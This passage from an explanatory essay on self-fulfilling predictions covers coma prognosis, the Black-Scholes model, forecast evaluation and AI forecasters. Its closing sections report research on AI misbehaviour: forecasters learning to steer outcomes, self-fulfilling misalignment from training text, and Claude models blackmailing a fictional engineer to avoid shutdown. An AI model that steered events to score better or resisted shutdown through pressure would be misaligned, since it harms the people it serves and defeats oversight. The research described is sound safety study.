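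### Predictions that lead to the end of life support

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling predictions are dangerous partly because they give no sign of error. People look for a mistake when a prediction fails, but these predictions come true. The clearest medical case is the prognosis for a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors test the patient's brain function over several days. If the prognosis is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient then dies as predicted. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes* describes such a decision for a 62-year-old man called Hans. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

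Mayli M., in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, calls a self-fulfilling prediction of death "transformative" if the patient would otherwise have recovered and "operative" if the patient would have died anyway. The two look identical in the hospital's records, so later studies that match test results to outcomes will count both as correct. A misleading test can therefore keep its reputation for accuracy.

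Researchers have tried to estimate the missing outcomes. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, had 38 experts review the cases of 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. For each case, three or four experts independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive with continued treatment. In 63.8 per cent of cases, at least one expert put that chance at 1 per cent or more.

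A case counted towards that figure even if only one expert saw a 1 per cent chance. All the experts saw a chance of at least 1 per cent in only 15.9 per cent of cases, and in 85.8 per cent they all put it below 10 per cent. They also knew that the patients had died, and their experience comes largely from hospitals where doctors withdraw life support. The estimates show how uncertain the experts are, and can't be used to work out how many patients would have lived.

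Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors kept treating them. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people in Germany who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A third had a good outcome a year later. Sixteen patients had two or more unfavourable results on their last tests in the first two weeks, and none of them had a good outcome. Larger studies in South Korea and Italy, where doctors seldom or never withdrew life support, also found no good outcomes among patients with pairs of unfavourable results.

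This makes it unlikely that withdrawal alone explains why the tests look accurate. But even if one in six such patients could recover, about one in 20 groups of 16 would have no recoveries. The timing of the tests also matters. In the first week, 15 patients had at least two unfavourable results, and one of them later had a good outcome. By the second week, that patient no longer had any unfavourable results. Goetze and colleagues note that doctors often withdraw life support between the third and tenth days.

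They also had to leave out patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support early. The excluded patients had test results similar to those of people who did badly despite continued care, which suggests that few of the excluded patients would have recovered. But this comparison relies on the tests whose accuracy is in question.

The German and American findings are compatible. Two or more unfavourable results seem to be a reliable sign of a poor outcome, but fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly had them. Doctors have to rely on weaker evidence for everyone else, and a mistaken prognosis is most likely to go unnoticed among those patients.

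### Option prices and the Black-Scholes model

The longest-running case comes from finance. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, called the strike price, by a given date. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, had helped to refine it. Traders can look up every input except volatility, which measures how much the share price fluctuates.

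Suppose a share trades at $100 with a volatility of 20 per cent a year. Ignoring interest, the formula values a three-month option to buy it at $100 at about $4. If the option is selling for $5.40, a trader can use the formula to work out the volatility implied by that price, which is 27 per cent. In the model, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility, whatever their strike prices, because they depend on the same fluctuations.

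One of the first traders to use the model told MacKenzie and Bamford (*Counterperformativity*) that option prices were 30 to 40 per cent above the model's values on the day the Chicago options exchange opened in 1973. By the second half of the 1970s, the discrepancies had become too small to matter economically, according to MacKenzie's *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003).

Traders' use of the model helps explain the change. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding two options on the same share that implied different volatilities. Traders would buy the cheaper option and sell the more expensive one, which pushed prices towards the pattern the model predicted. The model also helped make its assumptions more realistic. For example, it assumes that traders can borrow freely, and US regulators came to let options dealers borrow the full cost of their hedges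 (trades that offset risk) if the hedges were close to the size given by the model.

The model's fit then broke down. In the 1980s, large investors adopted "portfolio insurance", a hedging method based on the model, which required them to sell more as share prices fell. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent, its largest ever one-day percentage fall. Futures on another share index fell 29 per cent, which had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰ under the model's assumptions. To the extent that portfolio insurers' sales worsened the crash, it was an example of what MacKenzie and Bamford call "counterperformativity", where using a model makes the world less like the model. Options with different strike prices have implied different volatilities ever since. Traders call this pattern a "smile" because of its shape on a graph, and *From constant to rough* (2023) also dates it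 to the aftermath of the crash.

The formula therefore looks self-fulfilling until 1987 and self-defeating afterwards, but there are other explanations for both periods. The exchange opened just as traders began to use the formula. The exchange replaced one-off deals through brokers with standard contracts that professionals competed to buy and sell, which would probably have brought high prices down anyway. MacKenzie and Bamford accept that nobody can say how much of that fall came from the formula and how much from the exchange. Nobody can be sure how much portfolio insurance added to the crash, either. The smile could have appeared simply because traders had learned to fear crashes, whatever caused this one.

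*Constructing a market, performing theory* attributes the theory's success to changing markets and traders' use of it, not to the discovery of an existing pattern. The formula's poor fit in 1973 supports the claim that it did not describe an existing pattern. The best evidence that using the formula mattered is that options with different strike prices came to imply the same volatility, which is the relationship Black's subscribers were trading on. Competition explains why options became cheaper, but it doesn't explain this convergence as easily. The evidence is not conclusive, because there was no second exchange where traders lacked the formula.

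Not every formula would have worked. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that the claim that economics shapes markets can be trivially true, since markets consist of what people do. The opposite extreme is what MacKenzie calls the "crude claim" that any formula would have come true if people with enough authority had proposed it. A formula that priced every option at $1 would have ruined the traders who sold at that price, however eminent its inventors. The Black-Scholes formula could last because traders who used it to find mispriced options often made money. But its good fit in the early 1980s came partly from their trading, so that fit was poor evidence of what would happen once investors used the model to sell into a falling market.

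### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator can avoid much of this guesswork by preparing before the forecast comes out. The river authority could write down that it expects a 70 per cent chance of a flood if the town does nothing and 20 per cent if the town raises its wall by a metre. It should also record who will receive the warning, what they are likely to do and what they were already planning. The evaluator can then check what the town did and score the forecast that applied. A record made in advance also stops forecasters from explaining away every false alarm as a warning that people heeded.

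The next step is to find people whom the forecast doesn't reach. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a medical model to some caregivers at random, then comparing the outcomes of all their patients with those of patients whose caregivers didn't get it, as in the earlier school trials. If the hospital could randomise individual patients, about 30 in each group would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in survival from 40 to 10 per cent. Detecting a fall from 40 to 37 per cent with the same probability would take about 4,100 in each group. Randomising caregivers requires more patients, because people under the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

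One test is not enough if people's reactions to forecasts change. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a way to set aside a batch of cases at regular intervals and retest whether predictions are affecting outcomes. The test gives only a yes or no, so the evaluator still has to find out how large the effect is and whether it is good.

Sometimes a comparison group would be unethical, as it would be to withhold a credible flood warning from half a valley. But if a new warning system takes two years to install, the authority can choose at random which towns get it first. In intensive care, doctors can delay acting on a prognosis without hiding it. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial in cardiac arrest patients, generally requires doctors to wait for a formal assessment, at least three days into the trial, before withdrawing life support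 because of a presumed poor outcome. The doctor who makes the assessment doesn't know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice about withdrawal.

Finally, the evaluator should report accuracy and effect separately. Suppose the authority warns 100 towns that each has a 70 per cent risk of flooding if it does nothing. Eighty towns raise their walls, and 16 of them flood. The other 20 do nothing, and 14 of them flood. The forecast was accurate because 70 per cent of the towns that did nothing flooded, even though only 30 of the 100 towns flooded.

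If the two sets of towns faced the same risk, 56 of the 80 towns that raised their walls would otherwise have flooded, so the walls prevented about 40 floods. If those towns were already safer, the true number is lower, and river heights would help estimate how much lower. The warning may have prevented fewer floods than the walls did. If 30 of the 80 towns had already planned to raise their walls, the warning prevented about 25 of the 40.

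## AI systems as forecasters and as the subject of forecasts

An AI system that answers thousands of people separately can affect an event as much as the river authority's warning can. But while the authority knows which towns received its warning, the AI system's answers are not published, and no user knows what the others were told.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In the spring contest, people had taken the top two places and an AI had come third (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by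 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

### When many people ask the same forecaster

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked an AI forecasting system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7 per cent in five minutes, for $8. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human forecaster with an excellent record gave 5 to 10 per cent. A team of such forecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, so until recently few people could act on forecasts of this quality.

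Suppose the chance of a jam on a bridge is 0.9 − 0.8sp, where p is the AI's forecast and s is the share of drivers who ask for it. If 5 per cent of drivers ask, a forecast of 90 per cent leads to a jam 86 per cent of the time, an error nobody will notice. If 75 per cent ask, the same forecast leads to a jam only 36 per cent of the time, and the self-consistent forecast is 56 per cent. The error grows because wider use makes the response function steeper, even though the AI understands traffic as well as it did before.

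A good tournament record doesn't show how accurate a forecasting system will be once it is widely used. Questions in the Metaculus Cup have included who would win an election in Nepal and whether the United States would attack Iran. Hardly any voters or generals will have consulted the entries, so the contest tests forecasters on outcomes that their forecasts barely affect.

Using several AI systems may not spread the risk much either. If they draw on the same sources and give similar answers, their users will tend to act alike, as did the players in Fehr and colleagues' experiment who received similar private signals.

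AI forecasts also come with reasons, and people can react to the reasons separately from the probabilities. The 7 per cent forecast for colds came with the reason that a project to end them probably had too little money. A funder who looks only at the number may decide not to give, which makes success less likely, while one who takes the reason seriously may give more. Some of these forecasts are already public, such as those in Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which lists probabilities and reasons from three commercial systems beside expert forecasts.

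Alexander also asked two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, which Alexander's own movement is paying to promote. They put the chance at 1 and 2.2 per cent. Alexander kept supporting the project, but if the low forecasts led enough donors to give up, those forecasts would be partly self-fulfilling. Donors would learn more from two numbers, the chance with their money and the chance without it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the tasks that AI systems have not yet been shown to do well.

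### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine built only to predict. The worry is that it could become more accurate by making the world easier to predict.

Suppose a bank asks an AI whether a new shop will survive for two years, and lends only if the forecast is above 30 per cent. The shop has a 55 per cent chance of surviving with a loan and a 5 per cent chance without one. Forecasts of 55 and 5 per cent are both self-consistent, because each is correct once the bank has acted on it. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first and 0.05 for the second. An AI that has learned to get the best score will forecast 5 per cent, and the shop will probably close. Requiring the AI to be honest doesn't prevent this, because either forecast would be honest.

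Whether training teaches this depends on what happens to the outcomes when the system learns from its score:

| Training set-up | Does a more predictable world improve the score? |
|---|---|
| Predicting stored text or past events | No, because the outcomes have already happened |
| Refitting to new outcomes, taking them as given | No, though training may settle on either self-consistent forecast |
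| Scoring only answers that nobody reads | No |
| Trying different forecasts on live questions and repeating what scored well | Yes |
| Keeping whichever system has the best live record | Yes |

No-regret learning, another common method, also doesn't reward a system for influencing outcomes. The goal is to do about as well as the best fixed forecast would have done on the same sequence of outcomes. Because the comparison holds the outcomes fixed, the system gets no credit for making them predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no-regret learning leads to forecasts at or near self-consistent ones.

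Trial and error rewards forecasts that influence the outcome, but a learner may need many attempts to detect the benefit. In the earlier concert example, a forecast of 80 per cent had an expected score only 0.008 better than the honest forecast of 60 per cent. Single scores vary so much that a learner would need to try each forecast on about 5,500 concerts before the gain was twice its standard error. A newspaper would never collect that many, but an AI system that answers millions of questions could.

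Most AI forecasters are general language models with a program, called a scaffold, that guides their research. These models first learn from stored text, which their predictions can't change, so an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts could arise only later. It could arise if a company trains its system on live questions that its users act on. It could also arise without further training, if customers choose the company with the best record and some records are good because users made the forecasts come true.

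This argument is about what scores reward, and it isn't evidence that any AI forecaster steers events. Wang and Pfeiffer's simulated traders manipulated their forecasts when doing so benefited them, which shows that simple programs can learn to do this in a simple setting. Tournament results can't show whether current systems steer events, because tournaments measure accuracy on events that the entries barely affect. A better test would ask a system to forecast many simulated concerts and tell it in half of them that ticket buyers will see its forecast. If its forecasts in that half were consistently more extreme than the self-consistent figure, that would be a reason to worry.

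### Predictions about AI in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, including predictions that AI systems will deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down. Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions in ways like these. In March 2025 Alex Turner warned that training on such predictions might help to produce the behaviour, an effect now known as self-fulfilling misalignment. This could happen even if nobody believed the predictions, because a model could learn from the text that AI systems usually behave this way and then do the same when asked to act as one.

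In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained others on the ordinary text plus synthetic articles and stories, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. Some models instead got the synthetic text only in the final billion tokens of training, where it made up half of the text.

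The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They repeated the test after turning the models into assistants through further training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The finished assistants had no special instructions about how to behave.

| Text about AI | Raw model | Finished assistant |
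|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 35 |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31 | 31 |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51 | 27 |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 74 | 46 |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9 | 13 |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 1 | 15 |

For raw models, the results fit the hypothesis, and good examples have a very large effect. The synthetic documents described the same scenarios as these questions, so the models had in a sense been trained on the test. But good examples still cut misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent on 1,503 other questions that had no matching documents. Bad examples added throughout made no difference on those questions.

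The finished assistant trained on text about bad behaviour throughout training scored better than the one trained on ordinary text, at 27 per cent against 35 (lower is better). By this measure, the stories of misaligned AI were self-defeating. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning to represent bad behaviour early may make it easier to train out later, though they don't claim to understand the result. The same kind of text made the finished assistant worse when it came only at the end of training.

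Removing the existing discussion of AI lowered the finished assistant's rate by only four points. That comparison is the closest test of whether today's warnings do harm, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion along with the warnings. The study also trained only one model of each kind, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting over hours with real tools.

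### Larger models and later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. It compared a version trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, one trained on as many tokens about misaligned AI, and one trained on neither. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not safety training, which might have hidden differences between them.

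On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study. On most tests of conversation, the two kinds of document had similar effects, and both models did as well as the third or better. The model that had read about misaligned AI behaved best on one of those tests. The models' average results did not differ significantly on tests that required them to carry out tasks. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AI in the text behaves well. If that is right, the text affects behaviour but isn't a self-fulfilling forecast, because predictions of good and bad behaviour have much the same effect.

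Anthropic's results are more favourable to the hypothesis. In an earlier test, its Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to expectations about AI that the model had absorbed from text, including science fiction, and fell back on where its safety training had gaps. As evidence, the paper reports that in a related test Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The paper also reports that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

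The constitution documents described what the model's developer wanted, so the 46-point drop combines the effects of changed expectations and plain instruction. On a set of related tests, 85 million tokens of practice on scenarios resembling the tests cut misbehaviour from 22 to about 1 per cent, and 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude gave users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas worked as well.

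Text can also change what a model infers from its own conduct. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned in other ways. Documents that broke the association between this cheating and bad character removed the wider misalignment. A model trained on text that describes cheating as something only bad AI systems do may, after cheating, behave like a bad AI system in other ways.

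### How easily later examples override the text

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on an invented task of assigning crews to trading voyages. The largest model was first trained on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. The examples were therefore consistent with either following the charter or minimising cost. When the charter's choice was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, to favour the cheaper crew over the charter's, that rate fell to 13 per cent.

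For two rules that the later examples never demonstrated, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each experiment once, and behaviour in a made-up shipping office may be a poor guide to deception or power-seeking. Still, their results help to reconcile the other findings. Text about AI seems to set a default that affects behaviour when later training leaves a question open, but that direct examples can quickly replace.

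None of this is a strong reason to keep quiet about the risks of AI. Warnings also reach developers, who can test for the predicted behaviour and train against it, making it less likely. A developer who worries that warnings will be self-fulfilling can add examples of good behaviour to the training data, which worked much better than filtering in Tice and colleagues' study.

### Is a language model strongly anticipatory?

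A language model acting as an assistant comes close to strong anticipation in Dubois's sense. It predicts what an assistant would say next, and that prediction becomes what the assistant says, much as the diary entry helps bring about the dentist's appointment.

The label would be useful if it let a forecaster predict a model's behaviour from the model's expectations, but the shipping experiment suggests that such predictions can be badly wrong. Two models described and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, but one followed it 90 per cent of the time and the other 13 per cent. A forecaster who asked them what they would do would have expected both to behave the same way. It would be better to measure the response function, which here is how a model's behaviour changes with its training text.

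A longer loop fits Leydesdorff's social version of the idea better. People write about how today's models behave, and developers train the next generation on that writing. Suppose that ten extra points of misbehaviour in one generation lead, through this writing, to two extra points in the next, a slope of 0.2. The effect then shrinks to 0.4 points a generation later and soon disappears, but with a slope above 1 it would grow. The experiments can't be used to estimate the slope, because in each one the researchers trained a single generation on text they had chosen.
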